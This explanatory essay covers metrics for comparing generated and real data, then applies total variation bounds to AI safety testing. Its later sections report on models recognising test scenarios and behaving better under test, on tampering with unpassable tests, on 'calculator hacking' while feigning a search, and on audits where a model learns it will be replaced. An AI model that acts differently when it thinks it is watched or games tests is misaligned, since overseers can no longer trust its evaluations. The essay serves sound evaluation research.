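Text generators have the same two faults. A program that always picks the most probable next token tends to repeat itself in ways that people rarely do. A program that never picks improbable tokens can't produce some of what people write. KL(Q‖P) penalises the first fault and KL(P‖Q) the second, but either can be infinite. MAUVE, a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced for text, avoids this by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two. The steps are:

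1. Collect human-written texts and generated ones. The main experiments used 5,000 generated texts per system.
2. Run each text through a language model, GPT-2 Large, to get a vector of numbers called an embedding.
3. Sort all the embeddings into 500 clusters, and count the share of human texts and of generated texts in each. These shares stand in for P and Q.
4. For each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, form the mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ and compute KL(Q‖$R_\lambda$) and KL(P‖$R_\lambda$).
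5. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 by taking $e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}}$, plot the pairs as a curve, and measure the area under it.

The curve in the last step is a rescaled divergence frontier. As measured by the two KL divergences, no distribution is closer to both P and Q than the mixtures are. The area is 1 only if P and Q are equal.

When MAUVE is applied directly to the animal example, the even mixture gives KL divergences of 0.144 and 0.072 nats, so the curve passes through (0.49, 0.70). The area under the curve is about 0.62. Swapping the real and generated distributions, so that the model generates birds that never occur in reality, reflects the curve across its diagonal but leaves the area at 0.62. Because the MAUVE score is this area, it can't distinguish the two faults, although the curve can.

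Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods, for eight systems in total. They asked 214 crowd workers to compare pairs of continuations. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the workers' judgements was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.86 for how sensible and 0.81 for how interesting. A common alternative, which compares the perplexity of generated and human text under a separate language model, reached 0.81, 0.74 and 0.64. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.95 means the two rankings differ by two swaps of adjacent systems.

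The repetitive text that GPT-2 writes when it always picks the most probable token also scored only 0.02 on MAUVE, compared with 0.94 for the better of the two sampling methods. Pillutla and colleagues then generated nonsense whose perplexity matched that of human text. It scored best on the perplexity measure but only 0.06 on MAUVE.

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, asked whether the new divergence or the clustering accounts for these results. If $c$ is the cluster of a text $w$, then

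$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(w)\,\|\,Q(w)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(c)\,\|\,Q(c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(w\mid c)\,\|\,Q(w\mid c)\big).$$

The clusters capture only the first term on the right, so they can only understate the divergence between texts. The approximation is also poor in practice. The probabilities that Pimentel and colleagues derived from the clusters correlated negatively with GPT-2's own probabilities for its texts, while those from a simple model based on five-word sequences correlated strongly.

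Yet when Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences both from clusters and from estimated text probabilities, the cluster versions of all five agreed better with the same human judgements. Among the cluster versions, KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence slightly outperformed MAUVE's area. The team concludes that the clustering explains most of MAUVE's success.

The clusters reflect only some features of a text. Shuffling the words, swapping the first halves of texts or removing common function words raised the divergence. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human text hardly changed it, and the altered text still scored closer to human writing than the output of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Ignoring such details may help in ranking systems that already write grammatically, but a developer could exploit it to get a good score for obviously unnatural text. Both studies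 used GPT-2 systems, so the correlations may not hold for much stronger models.

### Counting nearest neighbours

Image researchers more often use a version of precision and recall that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019. It places a ball around the features of each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball constructed in the same way around the generated images.

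These scores estimate only which items each distribution can produce. If the features separate the animals well and the samples are large, the model that produces no birds has a precision near 1 and a recall near 0.75, and neither score reflects its surplus of dogs.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out two more problems. A real image far from all the others gets a huge ball, so implausible generated images inside it count as precise. The scores can also fall below 1 when the two distributions are identical. Vashist and colleagues compared two sets of real ImageNet photographs using $k = 1$ and got a precision of 0.51.

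Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, so one oversized ball matters less. The coverage score is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image. Even a perfect model has an expected coverage score below 1. A ball contains no generated image only if the $k$ nearest neighbours of its centre in the combined set are all real. If P equals Q and there are equal numbers of real and generated images, this happens with probability about $2^{-k}$, so the expected score is about $1-2^{-k}$.

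That makes it possible to interpret a result from Vashist and colleagues, who scored 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 against 10,000 photographs:

| $k$ | Precision | Coverage | Expected coverage if P = Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On this test, the coverage score can't distinguish the generator from a perfect one at any of these settings. Both scores also depend heavily on $k$, so a precision of 0.95 means little unless the researchers report $k$ and the score of a real sample.

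### Sanity checks

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of precision-like and recall-like scores through 14 simple checks with artificial distributions. They conclude that all current scores of this kind are flawed. No score met the criteria for detecting a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, or for telling continuous numbers from rounded ones. In another check, P and Q were uniform over two cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, so the correct precision and recall were both 0.2. None of the scores came close to this value in every setting.

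All six recall-like scores also failed a check in which the real data formed two clusters and the generated data formed one wide cluster covering both. Even when a score changed in the right direction, its value was hard to interpret. One precision-like score had a best possible value of about 0.5 in 64 dimensions, a value that indicated poor data in fewer dimensions. Density, which is usually about 1 for a perfect model, rose to about 200 in some high-dimensional cases where the model was not better.

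Räisä and colleagues conclude that researchers can use these scores with care to compare models, but not to establish that a model is good. They acknowledge the objection that artificial data lack the complexity of real data, but argue that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This argument is reasonable for high-dimensional features, where a difference in one dimension is easy to miss. However, they tested only single-number scores, so the checks don't cover the full precision–recall curves of Sajjadi and colleagues.

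The mathematics explains some of the failures. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, show that several nearest-neighbour scores estimate the average, over real or generated items, of some function of the ratio between the two densities. Coverage is roughly the share of real items for which $Q(x)/P(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Density estimates the average of the ratio itself:

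$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right] = \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} Q(x).$$

This equals 1 for any model that produces only items P can produce. For the birdless model it is $0.5\times1 + 0.25\times2 + 0.25\times0 = 1$. If P has positive probability density everywhere in feature space, the value is 1 for every model, however bad. Differences in density therefore come from the limited sample size and can disappear as samples grow.

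Fox and colleagues propose three measures instead, each of which is zero when P equals Q. The first, precision cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log P(x)$ over generated items minus its average over real ones. The second, recall cross-entropy, is KL(P‖Q). The third, recall entropy, is the entropy of Q minus that of P, so it is negative when the model's outputs are less varied than real data. Subtracting the third from the first gives KL(Q‖P), which Huszár divided into surprise and variety in the same way.

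For the birdless model, the first measure is 0, the second is infinite and the third is −0.5 bits. These values correctly describe a model whose outputs are plausible but not varied enough. In practice, Fox and colleagues estimate densities from distances to nearest neighbours, which keeps the values finite.

Two experiments tested the measures. The first removed generated images of 100 categories at a time from a set of 1,000 categories, and coverage and recall cross-entropy responded strongly. The second increased the guidance strength of a diffusion model, which makes images within each category more alike. Only recall entropy responded clearly to this, while coverage and recall cross-entropy changed only slightly. A model that draws every breed of dog but always in the same pose could therefore still have a good coverage score.

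### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues blame the balls themselves, because the balls extend far beyond the real data and an item anywhere inside one counts fully. In their example, two clearly different sets of points are each arranged in a pentagon. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1, and the Fréchet distance is zero because the means and covariances match.

They also encoded 5,000 photographs, added noise to the encodings and decoded them into visibly damaged pictures. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. Each damaged picture was a copy of a photograph in the reference set, so it could remain inside that photograph's ball.

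Their alternative measures distances directly. Chamfer fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Lower values are better for both. In the animal example, with large samples and a distance of 1 between categories, the birdless model has a fidelity of 0 and a coverage of 0.25. For the damaged photographs, fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as the noise increased.

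Vashist and colleagues then scored modern generators using 100,000 images from each, and the Chamfer distances reversed several rankings:

| Models compared | Score that favours the first | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 | FID: 1.24 and 1.48 | 68.96 and 61.67 | 57.05 and 54.47 |
| Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 | Fréchet distance on DINOv2: 88 and 109 | 60.66 and 58.00 | 54.09 and 53.91 |
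| IMM (one step) and DiT-XL/2 | Recall: 0.38 and 0.35 | 80.50 and 58.00 | 59.99 and 53.91 |

The first reversal may come from the features rather than the formula, because FID uses Inception and the Chamfer scores use DINOv2. With DINOv2 features, iMF-XL/2 also has the better Fréchet distance. The other two comparisons use DINOv2 features throughout, so a difference in features can't explain their disagreements. Those comparisons don't establish which score is right. Vashist and colleagues argue for their measure partly because it behaves as expected. For example, both Chamfer distances improve whenever IMM takes more sampling steps, while IMM's recall peaks at two steps.

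P and Q can differ even when both Chamfer distances are zero. With large enough samples, the model that draws too few cats scores zero on both, because every real picture has a close generated neighbour and every generated picture has a close real one. In finite samples, only an exact copy of the reference set scores zero on both. A perfect model does not, because fresh photographs are never identical to the reference photographs. On Inception features, 10,000 real images had a Chamfer fidelity of 10.59 against another 10,000. The generator iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 in what appears to be the same setting, slightly better than real photographs. A generator can do this if its outputs stay close to the most common kinds of picture.

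### Copied training data

A program that stores and replays its training images produces perfectly realistic pictures in nearly the right proportions. Theis's universal critic accepts a single copied picture because nothing in it suggests that it isn't real. But the program has learned nothing about real images outside the training set, and most common scores do not penalise it for this.

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared such a program with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Lower scores are better:

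| Score | GAN | Replayed training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural network critic, training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Neural network critic, test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Training images have nearly the same means and covariances as test images, so holding out test images is not enough to make FID penalise copying. The critic gives the GAN the better score only when the real images come from the test set.

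Gulrajani and colleagues argue that a benchmark can resist copying only if it needs a large sample from the model. Suppose that $m$ draws from a model are always enough to estimate a divergence to within $\varepsilon$, and that a second model only outputs items picked at random from a fixed set of $m^2$ draws from a good model. About 61% of the time, $m$ draws from the second model contain no repeats and are indistinguishable from $m$ draws from the good one. An estimate accurate for both models must therefore give them nearly the same value, so their true divergences differ by less than $2\varepsilon$.

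Now suppose the good model is P itself and the stored items are a training set. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, whose square root is roughly 1,100. Any divergence that researchers can always estimate accurately from 1,100 generated images must therefore be close to zero for a program that replays ImageNet. A divergence that needs more images can still reward copying, as FID does even though researchers usually compute it from 50,000 images.

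Researchers can train the critic in the table on about ten million generated images, far more than most training sets contain, so it can learn to recognise images the model has stored. It needs enough parameters to do this. Arora and colleagues proved that a critic with a limited number of parameters can't detect a model that replays enough items. Because the critic resembles the discriminator in a GAN, it may also favour models trained against a similar network.

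### Agreement between independently trained models

Another way to check for copying is to train two models on separate data and compare them. In 2024, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then gave both models in each pair the same starting noise. With small training sets, each model produced something close to one of its own training images, so the results differed. With large sets, the two models produced almost the same new face. Copying can't explain this match, since the models shared no training images.

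Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, ask whether such agreement also means that the models have learned P. They analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data are Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, and each dimension has variance 1, except that the data vary more along one hidden direction, with variance $1+\beta$. The generative model estimates the covariances from $n$ examples and uses them to turn noise into new items. Three things then happen at different sample sizes:

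- **Memorisation** fades quickly. The similarity between an output and the closest training item falls roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$.
- **Convergence**, the agreement between two models given the same noise, rises gradually and becomes substantial once $n$ is comparable to $d$.
- **Recovery** of the hidden direction begins abruptly when $n/d$ exceeds $1/\beta^2$. Below that threshold, the models learn nothing about it.

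With $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold for learning the most important pattern in the data is four examples per dimension. At that point, two models given the same noise already produce outputs with an average similarity of about 0.94 out of 1, though neither has learned the pattern. With $\beta = 4$, the models start to learn it at one example for every 16 dimensions, well before their outputs agree.

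Maillard and Goldt connect these quantities to distances between the learned and true distributions. Convergence bounds the KL divergence per dimension from above and below. Missing a single direction among thousands hardly changes this average, so a low value can hide a serious error in that direction. Recovery instead controls the maximum-sliced distance, the largest discrepancy along any one direction.

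The link between convergence and KL depends on the Gaussian assumption. Maillard and Goldt point out that two models can agree closely because both have missed the same categories. If both left out birds, for example, comparing them would not reveal the omission. The separation between convergence and recovery seems to extend beyond the simple model. After correcting for the fact that coarse patterns dominate the variation in any photograph, Maillard and Goldt found that agreement on the main hidden pattern rose abruptly with the size of the training set in diffusion models trained on celebrity photographs.

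### Less variety than real data

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) found in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that generated images are systematically less varied than real data. They used the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different items in a sample. To compute it, they built a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of items, divided it by the number of items, and took the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and $n$ if $n$ items have nothing in common.

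If two pictures have a similarity of 1 when they share a category and 0 when they don't, the real animal pictures score 2.83 and the birdless model's pictures score 2. On ImageNet and on collections of faces and everyday scenes, samples from every standard generator scored lower than real images at every sample size up to 20,000, the practical limit for computing the score.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that limited training data contribute to the gap. They prove that the expected logarithm of the score rises with sample size, so a training set has less measured variety than the distribution it came from. A model fitted to that set may have less variety too. Consistent with this, image generators trained on 10% or 50% of ImageNet had less variety than one trained on all of it, and a diffusion model trained on faces showed the same trend.

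But the size of the training set can't explain the whole gap. A program that replayed random images from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would repeat itself only about 170 times in 20,000 draws, so its score would be almost the same as that of fresh photographs. The generators therefore fail to reproduce even the variety in their training sets. Farnia and colleagues observed something similar in a generator trained on a small dataset, which overfitted but did not replicate enough of the training images to recover their variety.

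They also tested ways to correct the bias. One leaves the generator unchanged and gives more weight to its less common outputs. For images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, this raised the Vendi score from 889 to 919 and lowered the Fréchet distance from test images from 124 to 106, bringing the sample closer to the real data by both measures. Rewarding variety without a comparison to real data would be riskier. In the animal example, a model that drew cats, dogs, birds and foxes equally often would have a Vendi score of 4, higher than that of the real pictures, which never show a fox.

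## Real-or-generated tests with people and AI judges

A more direct way to measure realism is to show real and generated items to a judge, a person or an AI model, and count how often the judge tells them apart correctly. No judge can outperform the best possible distinguisher, so a judge's accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV).

### From accuracy to a lower bound

As with a trained classifier, a judge who sees single items, half of them real, and is right with probability $a$ shows that

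$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 2a-1.$$

If the judge accepts a share $r$ of the real items and catches a share $g$ of the generated ones, the same bound is $r+g-1$. This form is useful because many judges lean towards one answer. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* analysed the first ten answers of 15,205 people, who at first called 63% of the images fake, although this bias shrank after a few images. Someone who calls 63% of images fake at random catches 63% of the fakes but accepts only 37% of the real photographs, so the bound is zero. The share of fakes that people catch therefore means little unless researchers also report the share of real items they accept.

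In a forced choice between two items, the judge sees one real and one generated item in random order and picks the real one. This is easier: for the model that never draws a bird, the best success rate rises from 62.5% to 69%. The best success rate with pairs equals the AUROC of the best detector, so it can't exceed $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. If a judge takes the generated item for the real one with probability $w$, solving for TV gives

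$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1-\sqrt{2w}.$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time, the total variation distance between the real and generated data must be at least 0.80 if the judge saw single items, but only at least 0.55 if the judge saw pairs.

A protocol's name doesn't always indicate which formula applies. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) describe HYPE∞, a common protocol that scores an image generator by the share of wrong answers people give. They call it a two-alternative forced choice, but participants see one image at a time and choose between the answers "real" and "fake".

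### Faces and photographs

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults online between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person saw 20 portraits one at a time and judged whether each was real or generated. The real portraits came from a public photograph collection, and ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 generated the others from the same identities in July 2025. Mean accuracy was 85.2%, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.70 for this pool of portraits.

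Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.2 among people using computers. A follow-up, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that people in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. These figures imply lower bounds of 0.77 and 0.32 on the same total variation distance, both of which are correct, though the higher one is more informative.

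The follow-up gave 198 of the 210 portraits to 19 AI models, with the same four labelled practice images that people had seen. A selection of the results shows how much a judge's bias can cost:

| Judge | Real portraits accepted | Generated portraits caught | Accuracy | TV at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% | 0.28 |
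| Adults, average | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 0.86 |

Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labeled more than a fifth of the real ones as generated. To separate ability from bias, Kim and colleagues computed sensitivity, $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between a judge's average evidence for generated items and for real ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.41 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.13. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a judge with a sensitivity of 3.41 and no bias would be right 95.6% of the time. Under that assumption, the lower bound on TV would rise to 0.91.

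The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored 87.1%, about the same as young adults. Roughly four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% on the same portraits. The TV between the real and generated portraits had not changed, so the June score was not the limit of what a judge could detect.

The choice of items matters as much as the choice of judge. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, and the generated ones were carefully selected Midjourney pictures. Over 233 sessions of 20 images each, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy. With that many answers, 54% is unlikely to be luck, but it shows only that the TV is at least 0.08. Q here is the distribution of Midjourney pictures that a person selected, which may be much closer to real photographs than Midjourney's ordinary output.

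TV can also be very high when human accuracy is low. People misjudged more than a quarter of the images from the better generators that Ristori and colleagues studied. But for nine face generators, classifiers each trained on a single generator correctly identified an average of 99.5% of the generated faces and 99.3% of the real ones.

### Conversations

The Turing test applies the same idea to conversation. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the three-party version, in which a judge chats with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, then makes a forced choice about which is human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a persona, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 405B.

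As a measure of realism, a result of 73% is worse than a tie. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that a machine's optimal result in this test should not exceed 50%. If judges pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, they are misreading a detectable difference between its conversation and a person's, and an observer who reverses their answers identifies the human 73% of the time. If the two conversations are treated as independent draws, this implies a TV of at least 0.27.

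A result near 50% can reflect a small sample. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, the judges' final answers were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the study's criterion for passing, but with 33 definite answers, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

### Why realism matters in safety tests

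Developers test an AI model's behavior before release, often in a simulated workplace with simulated users. Here the generated item is the scenario. Let P be the distribution of scenarios the model will meet in deployment and Q the distribution of test scenarios. If the model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use.

TV limits how large that difference can be. Suppose the model's conduct depends only on the scenario $s$ it sees, meaning everything in its input, and let $b(s)$ be the probability that it shows some behaviour, such as deleting a file without permission. Then

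$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P\,b(s)-\mathbb{E}_Q\,b(s)\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

because $b$ takes values between 0 and 1, and TV is the largest gap that any such function can have between its two averages. In effect, the model's conduct is itself a distinguisher. A model that misbehaved in every scenario more common in deployment than in tests, and never otherwise, would reach the limit exactly.

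If the total variation distance (TV) between tests and deployment is 0.05, a behaviour that occurs in 2% of tests occurs in at most 7% of deployment scenarios. This guarantee is weak for rare behaviours, because even if a test suite finds no misconduct and TV is only 0.01, the model could still misbehave in one deployment scenario in a hundred.

To use this guarantee, a developer needs an upper bound on TV, but a judge's accuracy gives only a lower bound. A judge who can tell the two sets of scenarios apart can therefore show that the guarantee is too weak to be useful, but failing to tell them apart doesn't establish the guarantee. A high TV also doesn't mean that the model behaves differently in tests, since the scenarios may differ in ways that don't affect its behavior.

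### The realism win rate

In Petri, an open-source testing tool, one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the results of the tested model's actions. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, Anthropic, March 2026) measures how realistic these audits are. An AI judge compares pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real, and the realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge takes the audit transcript for the real one.

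The researchers ran 50 audits in which the tested model had to fix code that could never pass its tests, to see whether it would tamper with the tests. They paired each audit with 25 transcripts of one author's work with the coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the pairs. The audits' average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, and the judge described audits as "too clean" much less often.

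The two rates imply TVs of at least 0.70 and 0.19 by the formula for pairs. These bounds assume that the rates are exact and that each pair is one independent draw from each distribution, in random order. But the same 25 transcripts were used for all 50 audits, and they represent one researcher's work rather than deployment in general. The drop in the lower bound from 0.70 to 0.19 also doesn't show that TV itself fell, because a better judge might still have distinguished the improved audits from real work.

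The extra realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. That result is compatible with the inequality, which only sets an upper limit on the difference in behaviour.

Adding real materials did little when the scenario itself was implausible. In an audit where the model learns that a new version will replace it, the win rate stayed near zero even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19.3%. The comparison set here included real conversations with harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues found that when the judge compared real conversations with each other, it tended to mistake the ones with harmful requests for tests too.

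Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two sources of suspicion, the task and the simulated environment. They logged Claude Code use by their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, had a model summarise each task and then ran the same tasks in simulation. When the tasks were matched and the order was randomised, the best model tested picked out the simulation in 62% of pairs, which implies a TV of at least 0.13. When the simulated tasks instead offered chances to sabotage safety research, accuracy was high, and the models often cited the high stakes. Some of that suspicion may be unavoidable, because a test for rare and dangerous situations has to contain them more often than ordinary work does.

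### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take de-identified conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. Everything before that response is real, so the distribution of scenarios matches deployment except for changes in how people use the product.

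GPT-5.2 classified single transcripts as tests or real use. It flagged 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations and 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated ones as tests. It also flagged between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, so the total variation distance between each group and real use is at least 0.93. Many of its judgements seemed to be based on obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

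The rates for real and simulated conversations are only 0.26 percentage points apart. If the conversations are independent, that gap is about four standard errors, so the underlying rates may differ. But the gap gives a lower bound on TV of just 0.0026.

Simulation is harder when the model acts on files and networks, because nobody can run an unreleased model on live systems. For coding work by OpenAI employees, a second AI model therefore simulated the results of each action. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only network services.

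The judge compared only the final turns, so this is a narrower achievement than matching whole sessions. The simulator could also repeat results from the original session whenever the new model took the same action, in which case the two endings were not independent, although the formula for pairs assumes they are. The team also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so 49.5% is the result for a simulator tuned against this kind of judge.

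Williams and colleagues then compared predictions for GPT-5.4 with its behaviour after release. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The absolute difference is only 33.5 in 100,000, so a TV of about 0.0003 is enough to allow it. A judge could therefore be almost at chance even when the predicted rate of a rare behaviour is wrong by a large factor.

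Most predictions were much closer. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system, and they have since fixed some of those differences.

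### The order and format of the comparison

In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Menon criticized the realism win rate. Menon compared ten audits with ten real conversations and showed each pair to two AI judges in both orders. Both judges were more likely to accept an audit as real when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described a transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

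A judge's bias toward one position can invalidate the bound on TV if the order is fixed. If the real transcript always comes second, a judge who always picks the second is right every time without reading anything. When both orders are equally common, that judge is right half the time. A preference for one position then usually lowers accuracy, so the win rate overstates realism and the bound on TV is looser but still valid.

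Menon also asked the same judges to rate each transcript alone from 0 to 10. No audit's average rating was higher than any real conversation's, so the ratings predict a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the orders balanced, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

A bound on TV should use the format in which the judge does better, which here was the single rating. The single rating is also closer to the situation of a tested model, which sees one scenario without a real one beside it. Part of the gap between the formats may come from the method, because Menon averaged three ratings of each transcript before comparing them, and averaging reduces noise. The experiment was small and used only two judges, both from one company. Menon recommends balancing the order and using the win rate alongside other measures, and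 leaves open which format better reflects the awareness that matters in tests.

### Stronger judges and real starting points

More recent models are harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used each tested model to judge its own audits. A copy of that model also criticised the auditor's planned actions and chose the most realistic version before the audit continued.

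| Tested model and judge | Win rate, standard audits | Win rate with criticism | TV at least, standard | TV at least, with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The bounds use the formula for pairs, with the same idealisation as before. The model that guided each audit also scored it, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. Similarly, image generators trained on one feature network improve most on scores computed with that network. The audits also drifted from their assigned purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5.

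In a separate experiment, a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked the audit as the real transcript in 66% of pairs, and in 83% after refinement. Indistinguishable transcripts would give a rate of about 50%, so a higher rate, like GPT-4.5's in the Turing test, suggests a detectable difference. If the 83% rate is accurate, reversing Haiku's answers would identify the real transcript in 83% of pairs.

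Ahlqvist and colleagues also held the task fixed. They started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither criticism alone nor the use of a real coding agent's software alone raised the win rate to 20%. The simulated environments were therefore still easy to recognise, even though Souly and colleagues had found that older models judged matched tasks with near-chance accuracy.

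Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and let an auditor continue them. They measured each real session's win rate against 30 other real sessions rather than assuming it would be 50%. The ten source sessions averaged 43%, compared with 42% for the 90 audits that continued them and 29% for audits that an auditor built from scratch. Without the 43% baseline, a reader might have taken 42% as a sign that the continuations were slightly unrealistic.

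However, two kinds of transcript can have equal win rates and still be distinguishable. For example, pictures with a faint red tint and pictures with a faint blue tint could lose to ordinary photographs equally often, even if a judge could tell red from blue every time. Lim and Neo never showed the judge a continuation beside its own source. Much of each transcript was real, since the auditor added at most three exchanges. The same model served as both auditor and judge.

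### What a win rate of 50% would mean

A win rate of 50% would show that one judge, given one prompt and one pair of transcripts at a time, did no better than guessing. The lower bound on total variation (TV) distance would then be zero, which is uninformative because TV distance is never negative.

The average win rate can also hide large differences between audits. If a judge always recognises half of the audits and always mistakes the other half for real, the win rate is 50%, even though the judge reacts strongly to something in every transcript. Reporting the win rate for each audit would reveal this. A judge who always picks the second transcript also scores 50% when the orders are balanced.

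Rare scenarios are a more serious problem. Suppose one deployment scenario in a thousand is of a kind that never appears in the tests, and the two distributions otherwise match. TV is then about 0.001, and even a perfect judge would be right in only about 50.1% of pairs. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 50% would take more than two million pairs. If the model misbehaves only in those scenarios, the misbehavior will not appear in the tests.

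The result would be more useful if the judge were the tested model itself. If no test the model can carry out separates real from generated scenarios with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the rates of any behaviour differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because whether the model shows that behaviour is itself one of those tests. A win rate of 50% is evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small only if the question elicits every difference the model can detect. Menon's judges did better with single transcripts than with pairs, so a poor result in one format may understate what a model can recognise.
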